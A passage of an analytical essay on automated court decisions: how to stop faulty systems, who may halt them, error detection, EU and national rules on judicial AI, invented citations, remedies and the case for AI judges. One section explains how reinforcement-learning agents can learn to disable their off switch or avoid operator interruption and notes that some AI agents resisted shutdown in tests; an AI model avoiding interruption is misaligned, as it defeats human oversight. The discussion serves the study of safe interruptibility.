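When decisions take effect automatically, switching off the software is easier than stopping the effects of decisions it has already made. In the hypothetical $3,000 claim, the order has gone out and the defendant's employer may already be taking money from each pay packet. The employer will keep doing so until somebody tells it to stop.

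At the final stage, wrong orders stand unless a legislature makes an exception for faulty software. Such an exception would let people review those decisions, returning them to stage 4.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) argues that a stop button is of little use until the law settles how people may use it. For any system, he asks what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts.

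To see what happens in practice, Perez took about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. Two language models from rival companies classified each incident separately. Perez settled some of their disagreements himself and applied fixed rules to the rest.

In 972 incidents, about 80 percent, nothing interrupted the system. A technical cut-off inside the system caused only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies, public agencies, courts and infrastructure providers caused the rest.

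In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Authority was missing in 83 percent of these cases when the harm was informational and 90 percent when it was societal, but only 20 percent when it was physical.

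The database collects failures, and a system that somebody stops early may never make the news, so the 80 percent figure doesn't mean that people fail to stop four in five faulty systems. The legal share is even less reliable, because one coding rule treated harms from AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, and one of the two models cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases.

One example from the study may be more useful to courts than its percentages, because debt judgments have little in common with deepfakes. Judges kept using the COMPAS risk tool for years after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Neither the courts that heard challenges nor any other body stopped it.

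Perez also compared forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, and only three of those apply to a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again.

### What a court can switch off

Perez lists six places to intervene in an AI system that acts through other software: the model, its connections to other tools, the server that runs the surrounding program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Halting one can leave the others running.

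The most useful place to stop the system is probably its connection to the court's register of orders. A model's output is only text until a conventional program acts on it, as Perez explains, and people can stop that program by revoking its access. If the court withdraws the system's permission to enter orders, no new order takes effect, whatever the model writes. Staff can still use the model to search for page 41, and the records stay intact, whereas cutting the power might corrupt them.

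Stopping the system does not recall orders that have already been sent out. Employers, enforcement officers and credit agencies may all hold copies, and the court has no automatic way to stop them from acting on those orders. It needs a list of who received each order so that it can write to them the same day.

### Systems that learn to avoid interruption

AI safety researchers have studied the narrower problem of whether a system might learn to interfere with its own off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. If an operator keeps using the off switch just before the reward arrives, such an agent may learn to disable the switch. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the aim as designing agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions".

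Whether an agent learns the wrong lesson depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two common methods differ in one term:

- Q-learning: reward now + *γ* × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward now + *γ* × value of the next action the agent actually takes

Here *γ* is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose *γ* is 1, the reward now is 0, and the best next action is worth 10, but half the time an operator steps in and forces an action worth 0. The Q-learning estimate stays at 10, because the best action is still worth 10. The Sarsa estimate falls to about 5. If another route is worth 6 and no operator watches it, the Sarsa agent will take it to avoid the operator, and the Q-learning agent won't.

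*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines an agent as safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted again. Q-learning meets this condition if the agent explores enough. Sarsa needs only an easy modification to meet it, according to MIRI's announcement.

A court tool built on a finished language model usually isn't learning from rewards while judges use it, so the problem hardly arises. But a court could recreate it by retraining its system to close as many cases as possible without referring them to a person. Training would then favour treating a blurred date as clear, because marking it as doubtful would lead to a referral. Some AI agents have resisted shutdown in tests, but this matters little for a tool that only drafts, because its text has no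 effect until a person or another program acts on it.

Engineers who work on AI agents now want operators to be able to pause and redirect an agent as well as stop it, and to reverse what it has done, using controls that the agent can't tamper with. Reversal will be the hardest of these for courts, because cancelling an order in software doesn't return the month's wages that someone lost because of it.

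### Who may stop it

California's safety rules for oil refineries are a good model. As Perez describes them, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. In a court, any clerk, lawyer or defendant could recommend a halt, and a duty judge could order it the same day.

It helps to name that judge in advance and set the conditions for a halt, because people often don't stop a process even when they have the power to. Perez cites aviation research in which pilots broke off only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required them to break off every one.

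The problem is harder when organisations outside the court can stop the system. A justice ministry may own the court's computers, and a supplier can cut off a rented model. Judicial independence, the principle that nobody outside the court may influence how it decides, limits what either should be able to do.

Withdrawing a search tool poses little threat to judicial independence because judges still decide the same cases, but withdrawing a system that decides cases can change who wins. Suppose a court had granted nearly every debt request, as happened in Los Angeles, until a new automated system began refusing late claims. If debt buyers complained to the minister, the minister could restore the old approval rate by announcing a fault and handing the cases back to hurried staff, without mentioning any particular case.

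Banning everyone outside the court from stopping the system would go too far, because the supplier may be the first to learn of a security breach. A reasonable compromise would let a ministry or supplier halt the system for a few days, but only if it publishes a technical or security reason and the halt covers every case of the same type. A judge would then have to confirm or lift the halt, and only the court could decide what happens to pending and decided cases. Perez proposes similar limits on emergency orders against companies that run AI infrastructure, including stated reasons, a short expiry date and prompt review. Article 74(8) of the AI Act bars the public bodies that enforce the Act from interfering with judges acting in their judicial capacity.

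Suppliers can also stop a court without meaning to. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and it finished restoring access on July 1. A court with 30,000 cases a year that depended on one of those models could have had more than 1,500 cases waiting by then, even though nobody was trying to influence its decisions.

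### Ninety days before anyone notices

Suppose an automated system decides 30,000 debt cases a year, and an update introduces a fault that makes it wrongly approve 4 percent of them. If the court takes 90 days to notice, the system will already have made

30,000 × 90/365 ≈ 7,400 decisions,

of which about 300 are wrong. The damage grows in proportion to the delay.

| Time until the court notices | Decisions made | Wrong decisions |
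|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 575 | 23 |
| 30 days | 2,466 | 99 |
| 90 days | 7,397 | 296 |
| 1 year | 30,000 | 1,200 |

Ninety days isn't an especially gloomy assumption. If staff read a random 300 files a year, they will have read 74 after 90 days, and the chance that at least one contains the fault is

1 − 0.96⁷⁴ ≈ 95 percent.

Reading 1,200 files a year would give the same chance after about 23 days, when the system would have made about 75 wrong decisions instead of 300. The Los Angeles auditors took an average of 14 minutes a file, and at that rate the larger sample would take 280 hours a year to read.

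A single wrong decision doesn't prove the system is faulty, since even a good system makes mistakes. If a good system is wrong 1 time in 1,000, a sample of 74 decisions will contain an error about 7 percent of the time. A court that halted the system at the first error would have a false alarm every three or four years. If the court waited for two errors, false alarms would be very rare, but after 90 days it would still have missed the 4 percent fault about one time in five.

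Stopping at the first error seems right for debt cases, because a false alarm makes creditors wait a few days while staff read another hundred files, but a missed fault costs defendants part of their wages.

The court also shouldn't wait to find the cause of a problem before it stops the system. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of a second crash and before anyone had established the cause. Perez notes that even then it was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act.

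A court could also make the system stop by default. Perez discusses proposals for computer chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their authorisation. A court could do this without special chips by having the system's permission to enter orders expire every Friday unless a judge had read that week's sample and renewed it. A busy judge might renew it without reading anything, but the system would stop if everyone forgot.

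### Whose knowledge counts

The first person to notice a fault may be a legal aid lawyer with three clients whose payment dates the system has misread in the same way. Most AI rules give such people little standing. In almost every instrument Perez examined, the information that can justify a stop comes from the regulated company. Railways, by contrast, have long let passengers raise the alarm, although the driver may decide where to stop.

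Courts have particular reason to listen to outsiders, because a correct ruling in one case may have no effect on the next, as happened with Robodebt.

If every complaint could halt the system, debt buyers could use complaints to get rid of one that is strict with them. It would be better to require the court to check a set number of similar files within a few days of a credible report. The decision to halt the system would then depend on what the check found, regardless of who complained.

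The court itself may not know enough about the model it uses. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on hiring software built on another company's model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes how the builder may struggle to get technical information from the model's supplier, which makes it harder for the employer to oversee the software. Similarly, a court with a rented model can see that the dates are coming out wrong, but it may have to rely on the supplier to say whether the model has changed.

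### The EU's stop button and the safe state

One of the AI Act's two main provisions on stopping a high-risk system in use is Article 14(4)(e). It requires the provider, usually the company that supplies the system, to build it so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state".

Article 26(5) requires the deployer, which here would be the court, to monitor the system in use. If the court has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices such products.

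Perez identifies several weaknesses in this arrangement. The supplier writes the instructions, the deployer judges for itself whether the risk is serious enough, and nobody has to confirm that the system has actually stopped. The authority can't stop the system directly. It can require the supplier to fix, withdraw or recall it, but may allow up to 15 working days. In the debt example, those three weeks would mean about 1,700 more decisions, around 70 of them wrong.

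The Act also doesn't define a safe state. For a factory robot the meaning is fairly obvious, but stopping one part of a larger system can make the rest more dangerous. Perez gives the example of an oil train that was parked above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut down its engine, as railway instructions directed. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

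In a court, deadlines and enforcement continue when the software stops.

| Situation when the system halts | What continues | What would make it safer |
|---|---|---|
| A creditor is about to sue | The time limit for suing | Accept and date new claims even if nobody can process them yet |
| A defendant has thirty days to object to an order | The thirty days | Pause the deadline until a person has checked the order |
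| An employer is deducting wages | The deductions | Tell the employer to pause, or have the court hold the money |
| Someone is in jail awaiting a release decision | Detention | Bring the person before a judge within a day |

The first three arrangements mostly preserve things as they are until people catch up. That doesn't work for detention, because freezing a case keeps a person who should be free in jail, and releasing everyone automatically may free someone dangerous. Stopping the system is safe only if a judge is available to decide, and no supplier can build that into the stop mechanism.

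### Finding and reopening the wrong decisions

Once the system has stopped, the court has to find about 300 wrong orders among 7,400. It needs a record of what the system read, which version was running and what it produced. If the fault affects only scanned statements, and one file in ten contains one, staff can use the record to pick out those 740 files and read them in about 170 hours. Without it, they would have to read all 7,400, which would take about 1,700 hours, nearly a full working year for one person. Perez recommends keeping essential records where the system can't change or delete them.

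The court could avoid this work by writing to all 7,400 defendants and inviting them to apply, but few would. If 6 percent of those with a wrong order responded, the same share as in Los Angeles debt lawsuits, and all of them won, the court would correct 18 orders and leave about 280 wrong ones in force. To correct the rest, the court has to reopen those cases on its own initiative.

Cancelling all 7,400 orders would reach everyone too, but it would undo some 7,100 sound judgments. It seems fairer to suspend enforcement of all of them while staff read the files, and then cancel only the wrong ones. Defendants who had already paid under a wrong order would still need their money back. If the debt buyer had gone out of business by then, somebody else, most obviously the court that issued the order, would have to repay them.

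A waiting period before enforcement would reduce that problem. Perez suggests delaying the final effect of certain automated actions so a person has time to intervene. If nobody could enforce an order in its first 30 days, about 100 of the 300 defendants would not yet have lost any money when the system stopped. A 90-day wait would protect nearly all of them, but it would also make every creditor with a valid claim wait three months.

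### Enough people to take over

All of this takes staff, and a court that automated to save money may no longer have them. Debt requests would keep arriving at about 577 a week, while a reviewer who works 1,800 hours a year and spends 14 minutes on each file can decide about 148 a week.

| Reviewers available | Requests decided per week | Backlog after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6,900 |
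| 1 | 148 | 5,100 |
| 2 | 297 | 3,400 |
| 4 | 577 | None |

Four reviewers can just about keep up with new requests, but they have almost no time to reread 7,400 old ones. If they spent four minutes on each file, as the Los Angeles court's attorneys now do, little more than one reviewer could handle the new requests. But that kind of review let so many defective claims through.

A court with nobody in reserve has a strong reason not to use its stop button. The duty judge would have to weigh a suspected fault in 4 percent of cases against the certainty of delaying all of them, and might well decide to wait for better evidence. We can't tell from Perez's data whether this kind of trade-off explains the 340 incidents in which people had a stop and didn't use it, but it would be a good reason to expect the same in courts.

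The size of the reserve depends on the harm that delay causes. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be required to maintain a defined minimum service when AI fails. For a court, that minimum would include decisions on detention and on protection from violence, which can't wait. Most debt buyers can wait, so a court that automates default judgments could manage with one or two reviewers and a temporary backlog. If a court automates release decisions, it would need nearly as many judges on call as it had before, and would save much less than the supplier estimates.

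Until they are needed, members of the reserve can read the random samples and decide some cases without the system, which would also help keep their skills from fading.

Going back to an earlier version of the software requires no extra staff. This works well if an update caused the fault and the supplier still offers the old version. It won't help if a party to a case has planted text that fools both versions.

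Before the system starts again, somebody has to decide that it is safe. US regulators set no date in advance for the 737 MAX's return. They let it fly again only in November 2020, and each aircraft needed specified repairs before its next flight. A court could similarly require the corrected system to pass the original test again, and to handle correctly the 300 cases it got wrong and fresh files of the same kind. The duty judge should decide whether to restart the system, because the supplier wants its product back in use and the court's administrators might want that just as much after twelve weeks without reviewers, with 6,900 requests waiting.

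## What the law allows at each stage, and who answers for errors

The EU's rules on stop buttons and on suspending faulty systems don't bind any court yet. They are among the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which were due to apply to courts' AI from August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that installed a system in December 2026 and didn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than three and a half years before the duties applied.

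Data protection law, court policies and advice to judges already apply to AI in courts. Some of these rules limit how AI can be used in the preparation stage, while others set a limit only at the point where the judge is no longer involved.

### Lines inside the preparation stage

Annex III of the AI Act lists systems meant to help courts establish what happened, work out what the law says, or apply it to a case. These systems are high-risk, so courts may use them, but suppliers and courts have duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it doesn't materially influence the outcome, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, or only prepares for an assessment.

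The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these terms and give examples for courts. The examples fit the five stages fairly well.

| Stage | Not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Transcribing hearings, keyword searches, chronologies of the evidence, proofreading a judge's text | Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of the case |
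| Recommendation | None listed | Suggesting how the law applies, or whether a claim is admissible |
| Sign-off and beyond | None listed | Drafting judgments, small-claims decisions or payment orders |

In the hypothetical $3,000 claim, the high-risk duties would apply to a tool that marks the payment date as failed, but not to one that lists every page mentioning a payment.

The Commission seems too relaxed about tools that build chronologies. It reasons that such a tool organises material "without analysing, evaluating or drawing conclusions from that material". But a tool that builds a timeline from a long file has to choose which events to include. If it leaves out the account statement on page 41, the judge sees a timeline in which the debt still appears recent enough to sue over.

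Classification also depends on what the supplier intended the system to be used for. A general chatbot that a law clerk uses, as in Judge Wingate's chambers, is not a product intended for courts. If a court officially adopted the same chatbot to analyse cases, Article 25 could make the court responsible for the supplier's duties.

England and Wales also distinguish between preparatory tasks, but only in advice to judges. The October 2025 version of the senior judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI): Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* says AI may be useful for summarising and administrative work. It recommends against using AI for legal analysis, or for research that the judge cannot verify independently. Research was the most common use of AI among the American federal judges surveyed in 2025, but they mostly used legal publishers' tools, while the English guidance mainly addresses public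 chatbots.

### When a recommendation counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older than the AI Act and covers software of any kind. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. Only the last exception is much use to a court, since defendants have rarely made a contract with one or consented to an automated decision.

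In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it much less certain that the word "solely" exempts any system in which a human makes the final decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave a general outline, withheld the details as a trade secret, and maintained that its customers made the actual decisions.

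The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank would not know how to.

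This test depends on how much the human relies on the output, so it can cover cases that the five stages miss. If a judge accepts every recommendation without reading it, the reasoning in *SCHUFA* suggests that the system may already be making the decisions.

Proving that would be difficult, because frequent agreement is poor evidence of reliance, as the Dane County bail trial showed. A litigant would need a similar experiment on the court's own system.

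It is also unclear whether *SCHUFA*, which concerned a company selling scores to banks, applies to a judge using the court's own software. Data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so another judge would probably have to decide that question.

Brazil bans one kind of recommendation outright. Resolution 615, which the National Council of Justice adopted in March 2025, prohibits systems that support judicial decisions by assessing people's personality, characteristics or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending. American bail scores, which use age and criminal record, would seem to fall under the ban.

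### Lines where the judge drops out

No article of the AI Act forbids an automated judgment. Recital 61 allows AI to support judges but adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". This wording seems to rule out the last two stages, but a recital explains a law and does not bind anyone by itself.

A system that replaces a judge is probably on the high-risk list, although a supplier might argue that it falls outside the list because it doesn't "assist" a judge. Accepting that argument would mean regulating assistants more strictly than replacements. The Commission's examples also include a system that generates "(draft) decisions" in small claims, and the brackets suggest that the Commission had finished decisions in mind too.

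Germany's payment order software shows a larger gap. The AI Act is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it probably does not cover this software, which has issued millions of enforceable orders. Yet a tool that drafts one order for a judge to check is high-risk under the Act. The German system is lawful under the GDPR because the country's code of civil procedure authorises machine processing and the debtor can bring in a human by objecting. European law therefore permits stage 4, at least where a statute provides for it and lets people bring in a human.

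Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, would guarantee access to a human judge and provide that the output of generative AI is never binding. Read literally, the second provision would bar language models from stage 4 but not rule-based software.

In China, the Supreme People's Court's December 2022 opinion on AI explicitly bars AI from deciding cases in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI results only for reference, and they carry the final responsibility. The opinion also lets users stop using an AI tool at any time. This right may be of little use to a judge who has several hundred cases a year and is expected to record reasons for rejecting the system's advice.

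Brazil's resolution similarly forbids judges to let a language model decide on its own, and requires them to direct, check and revise its work. But it treats drafting text for a judgment as low risk, provided the judge gives the instructions and supervises the final version. The same tool would be high-risk in the EU. Brazil relies much more on the judge's review, but the resolution sets no minimum time for it, so a judge who signed forty drafts in an hour could still claim to have supervised them.

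### Invented cases in Quebec

In March 2026 the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment referred to cases that do not exist. The court had ordered payment of more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case, according to *Where's the source for this?*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine *National*. The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment cites fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions. This was the first allegation that AI-generated errors had got into a Canadian court's decision.

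Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI, although Lee (2026) treats it as established in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*. Invented citations are fairly strong evidence, but circumstantial.

The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that judges had expressed interest in AI as early as 2024, and that several were already using it personally, without any oversight from the court. The court responded with a supervised trial. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), the March report then made the work on common rules more urgent.

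On 31 August the chief justices of Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts signed the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's guidelines, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. They announced the guidelines four days later in a Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec press release, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), which calls them recommendations.

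The wording is stricter than that status suggests. A judge "must not" use AI if doing so would have the purpose or effect of determining the outcome, assessing credibility, interpreting disputed facts or their relevance, or formulating reasons. The guidelines also advise against using AI for substantive legal reasoning or to draft any part of the analysis.

Under the Quebec rules, a judge may consider using AI to correct, reword or translate text the judge has already written, except draft judgments. Lee and CFJC Today both report this permission without the exception, which is its main limit. Judges may also use AI to find information within a particular document, to summarise testimony in purely descriptive terms, and to put events in order if the judge has already identified them. The Quebec rule on chronologies is safer than the Commission's because the judge chooses the events.

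The rule on summaries is harder to apply. A tool may make a "descriptive" selection, which reports what somebody said or wrote and in what order, but not a "normative" one, which determines what is relevant or credible. However, every summary leaves something out, and in effect treats it as irrelevant. The guidelines deal with this by requiring the judge to check the summary against the source.

Because of confidentiality, a cautious judge can do much less with AI on a pending case than the list of permitted uses suggests. None of the four courts yet provides its judges with an approved tool, and judges should not give outside tools their draft judgments, notes on pending cases or legally protected information. According to an optional checklist attached to the guidelines, very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside those categories.

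Another item on the checklist is whether the judge did their own analysis before opening the tool and kept a record of it. This is a sensible precaution against anchoring, but it would be more useful if it were required.

In October the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, updated its guidelines. Vernier (2026) reports in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* that the council sorted uses of AI into permitted, limited and forbidden.

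### Whether the losing party will know

Lee points out that the Quebec guidelines do not require judges to disclose that they used AI, so a losing party may learn of it only by finding a faulty citation. English judges have no general duty to describe their preparatory work either. In Brazil, judges may choose whether to mention AI in a decision, but the court's internal system must automatically record its use. From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will require courts to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

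Of these, the Brazilian record is probably the most useful after something has gone wrong, because investigators can use it to find every affected case. It doesn't help a party who needs to know before the appeal deadline.

Under the Quebec guidelines, judges remain responsible for every fact and citation, and "no error can be attributed to the tool used". A party who finds an invented case therefore doesn't have to prove where it came from. England, Brazil and China also hold the judge responsible. Ben Green's criticism of human oversight applies to all of these rules if the court gives the judge too little time to check.

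### Appealing the decision or suing the judge

An appeal is the ordinary remedy for a wrong decision, but a judge's reliance on AI may not be enough to win one. Lee discusses *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital*, in which a trial judge had copied most of the reasons from the winning side's written arguments. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 2013 that copying does not automatically invalidate a judgment. The appealing party must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently.

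Lee's view that a judgment written with AI would probably fail that test seems too confident. In *Cojocaru*, the judge copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs from one side's arguments, and the Supreme Court still refused to set the judgment aside on that ground. AI text might fare worse, because the other side in *Cojocaru* had been able to answer the arguments that the judge copied. But the presumption that judges do their job would still favour the judge.

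In the United States, a litigant sued a Nevada state judge, alleging that the judge had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling in the litigant's case. The litigant argued that a ruling without human thought is not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegates the whole decision acts without jurisdiction. On August 12, 2026, the federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the lawsuit, *Phillips v. Parlade*. American judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, and Navarro found that issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function.

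She did not find that the state judge had used AI. Eugene Volokh explains in Reason that the claim fails even if the allegation is true, and that the litigant can still appeal in state court or raise the matter in disciplinary proceedings.

The result is not surprising, because immunity protects judges from being sued by everyone who loses, and it would protect them much less if an allegation of AI use were enough to get around it. But the test Navarro applied depends on the kind of act, where it took place and its connection to the case, not on who did the thinking. A judge who signs a draft without reading it therefore has the same protection as one who spent a week on the file.

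Judges can face discipline for that kind of carelessness. They may receive a warning or be removed from office, but discipline doesn't change the judgment or compensate the person who lost.

### Challenging an arbitrator who used AI

Arbitrators' decisions are harder to appeal, so parties who suspect AI use have to argue that the arbitrator did not do the job at all. *LaPaglia v. Valve* was the first attempt to get an American court to rule on this argument, according to Bloomberg Government. LaPaglia accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute with Valve, a video game company, and of combining claims without consent. In December 2025 a federal court in California dismissed the petition without ruling on either accusation. It lacked jurisdiction because the case raised no question of federal law and the amount in dispute did not meet the $75,000 threshold.

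Someone challenging a $3,000 award would face the same obstacle and normally have to go to state court. The California Senate passed a bill in January 2026 to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the state Assembly. The law professor David Horton warns that a complete ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law.

A Quebec court did address this question. A care provider in Montreal had claimed about C$1.2 million in unpaid fees, and in August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, rejected the claim because the notice of dispute had come too late. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the award cited five sources that do not exist (three court cases, an academic article and an arbitration award) and one real ruling that did not support the point it was cited for.

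Bad reasoning alone would not have overturned the award. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026) explains that a court may not review an award's merits, and that even a surprising or legally fragile award stands. The claimants therefore argued that Jeanniot had breached the arbitration procedure by delegating part of his decision to AI. They also argued that the contractual deadline was unlawful.

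On 22 April 2026 Judge Martin Sheehan annulled the award because, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the arbitrator had impermissibly used AI in drafting it. Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award* (2026) describes the ruling as the first Canadian decision on AI use by a decision-maker rather than a party. The claimants did not win their money; Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that Sheehan gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

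An American court might not go as far. Horton doubts that an invented citation would be enough by itself. Jeanniot's case also depended on a human having a duty he could fail to perform. If the parties had agreed to let a machine decide, they could hardly complain that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to one.

### When no human made the decision

If an automated system in California wrongly granted the $3,000 claim and no judge saw the order, the defendant would have several possible remedies, all weak.

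| Remedy | What it could achieve | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Objection or appeal | A human decides whether the debt was too old | Deadlines at stage 4; unavailable at stage 5 |
| Discipline | Sanctions for a judge | No judge decided the case |
| Claim against the supplier | Compensation | The defendant has no contract with the supplier |
| Claim against the court's managers | Compensation | They may be immune |
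| Claim against the debt buyer | Compensation and a small penalty | The defendant has to discover the error |

An objection is the only remedy that reliably leads to a new decision. California already lets people ask a court to set aside a default judgment, generally within six months if they failed to respond because of an excusable mistake, and up to two years if the papers never reached them. A legislature that authorised automated orders could keep or extend those rights.

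Suppliers are hard to sue because the loss is purely financial. American negligence law usually gives no compensation for such losses to people who have no contract or special relationship with the supplier. The EU's new product liability directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for wages taken under a wrong order. The court could sue the supplier if their contract allows it, but any damages would go to the court.

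An American supplier might also claim judicial immunity. In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), the US Supreme Court refused to give court reporters absolute immunity because, unlike judges, they do not exercise discretionary judgment. By that reasoning, a supplier whose software only transcribes hearings would have a weak claim. The claim might be stronger if the software decided cases, so the supplier's legal risk could fall as its product took over more of the judge's work. No court appears to have ruled on this, and a judge might well reject the claim on the ground that software does not exercise judgment.

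That leaves the people who chose to install the system. People whom Michigan's MiDAS system had wrongly accused of fraud sued individual officials of the state unemployment agency, and in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* a federal appeals court allowed their due process claims to go ahead. Judges who manage a court have more protection than agency officials, but it doesn't cover everything they do. The Supreme Court held in *Forrester v. White* (1988) that a judge who dismisses an employee is acting as an administrator and has no absolute immunity. Buying software looks like an administrative act too. But if the judges introduced the system by adopting a court rule, they could argue that they were acting as legislators, who are also immune.

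A claim against the debt buyer avoids all these questions, because it doesn't matter who decided the case. California's Fair Debt Buying Practices Act forbids debt buyers to sue or start arbitration over a consumer debt that is too old. A court can award the defendant's actual losses, a further $100 to $1,000, and legal costs. The debt buyer has a defence if the mistake was unintentional and happened despite reasonable procedures to prevent it. The defendant generally has one year to sue, but would first have to find out about the statement on page 41.

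## Whether an accurate machine should be allowed to judge

Few defendants would need those remedies if the system almost never made a mistake. Suppose a court's tests show that the system is wrong in fewer than 1 case in 1,000 and that hidden text doesn't change its decisions, and a duty judge can stop it the same day. It still isn't obvious that the court should let it decide cases.

### The case for AI judges

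Bridget McCormack, the American Arbitration Association's chief executive and a former chief justice of Michigan, answers many objections to AI judges by asking "As opposed to what?" In The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, she cites DNA exonerations as evidence that 3 to 5 percent of criminal convictions are wrong, an error rate that would be unacceptable for landing planes. DNA can settle guilt only in certain crimes, so the error rate for other crimes could be quite different. She also says that 92 percent of Americans can't afford help with their legal problems.

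Human judges also disagree. Buckland's *AI, Judges and Judgement* cites research on American asylum cases in which one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. If the two judges saw similar applicants, the choice of judge decided the outcome for at least 83 percent of them.

Research on bail suggests that consistency is valuable in itself. Posner and Saran discuss a New York study which estimated that a statistical model could cut jailing by 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that, in the same research, even a model trained only to predict the judges' own decisions did better than the judges. It seems to have copied their general approach without the distractions of individual cases.

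The machine seems to compare especially well with human courts in Los Angeles debt cases, where court attorneys spend about four minutes on each request and the court rarely refuses one. A system that reliably found page 41 would protect the defendant in the hypothetical $3,000 claim better than the present court does, even if the defendant never responded. This is the best argument for replacement, because these defendants would give up very little human judging.

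The argument about access is weaker here. McCormack hopes that cheap decisions will let people resolve disputes that aren't worth the trouble now. But cheap decisions also make it cheaper to sue, and debt buyers might pursue small debts they currently ignore.

McCormack would never let AI decide criminal cases or disputes between people and the government. She argues that these belong in public courtrooms, before appointed or elected judges.

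### Whether the parties have really agreed

In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests that courts try AI in minor cases if all parties consent. Lat was about to contest a traffic ticket and would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" months earlier. He adds that a pilot could let the parties appeal to a human judge.

Lat's consent is easy to accept as free because he knew what the dispute was about, had little to lose, and could have waited for a judge. Consent given in advance can be harder to accept as free. The AI Arbitrator takes a case only if both sides agree, but according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026), they can agree before or after a dispute arises. Two construction companies with lawyers can protect their own interests either way. A credit card customer, however, has to accept the bank's terms or go without the card, and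 is unlikely to be thinking about how an arbitrator would read an account statement.

McCormack replies that her association makes businesses submit their consumer clauses and meet its fairness rules. She also says people are more likely to get a hearing in arbitration than in court. That may be true, but it concerns the quality of arbitration and doesn't show that the customer had a choice. She concedes that other providers may offer less help to people without lawyers.

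Asking for consent after the dispute has arisen solves most of this problem, but it rules out the cases where automation would help most. Most defendants in Los Angeles debt cases never respond, so they can't consent. A legislature would have to authorise automated default judgments, as Germany's did for payment orders.

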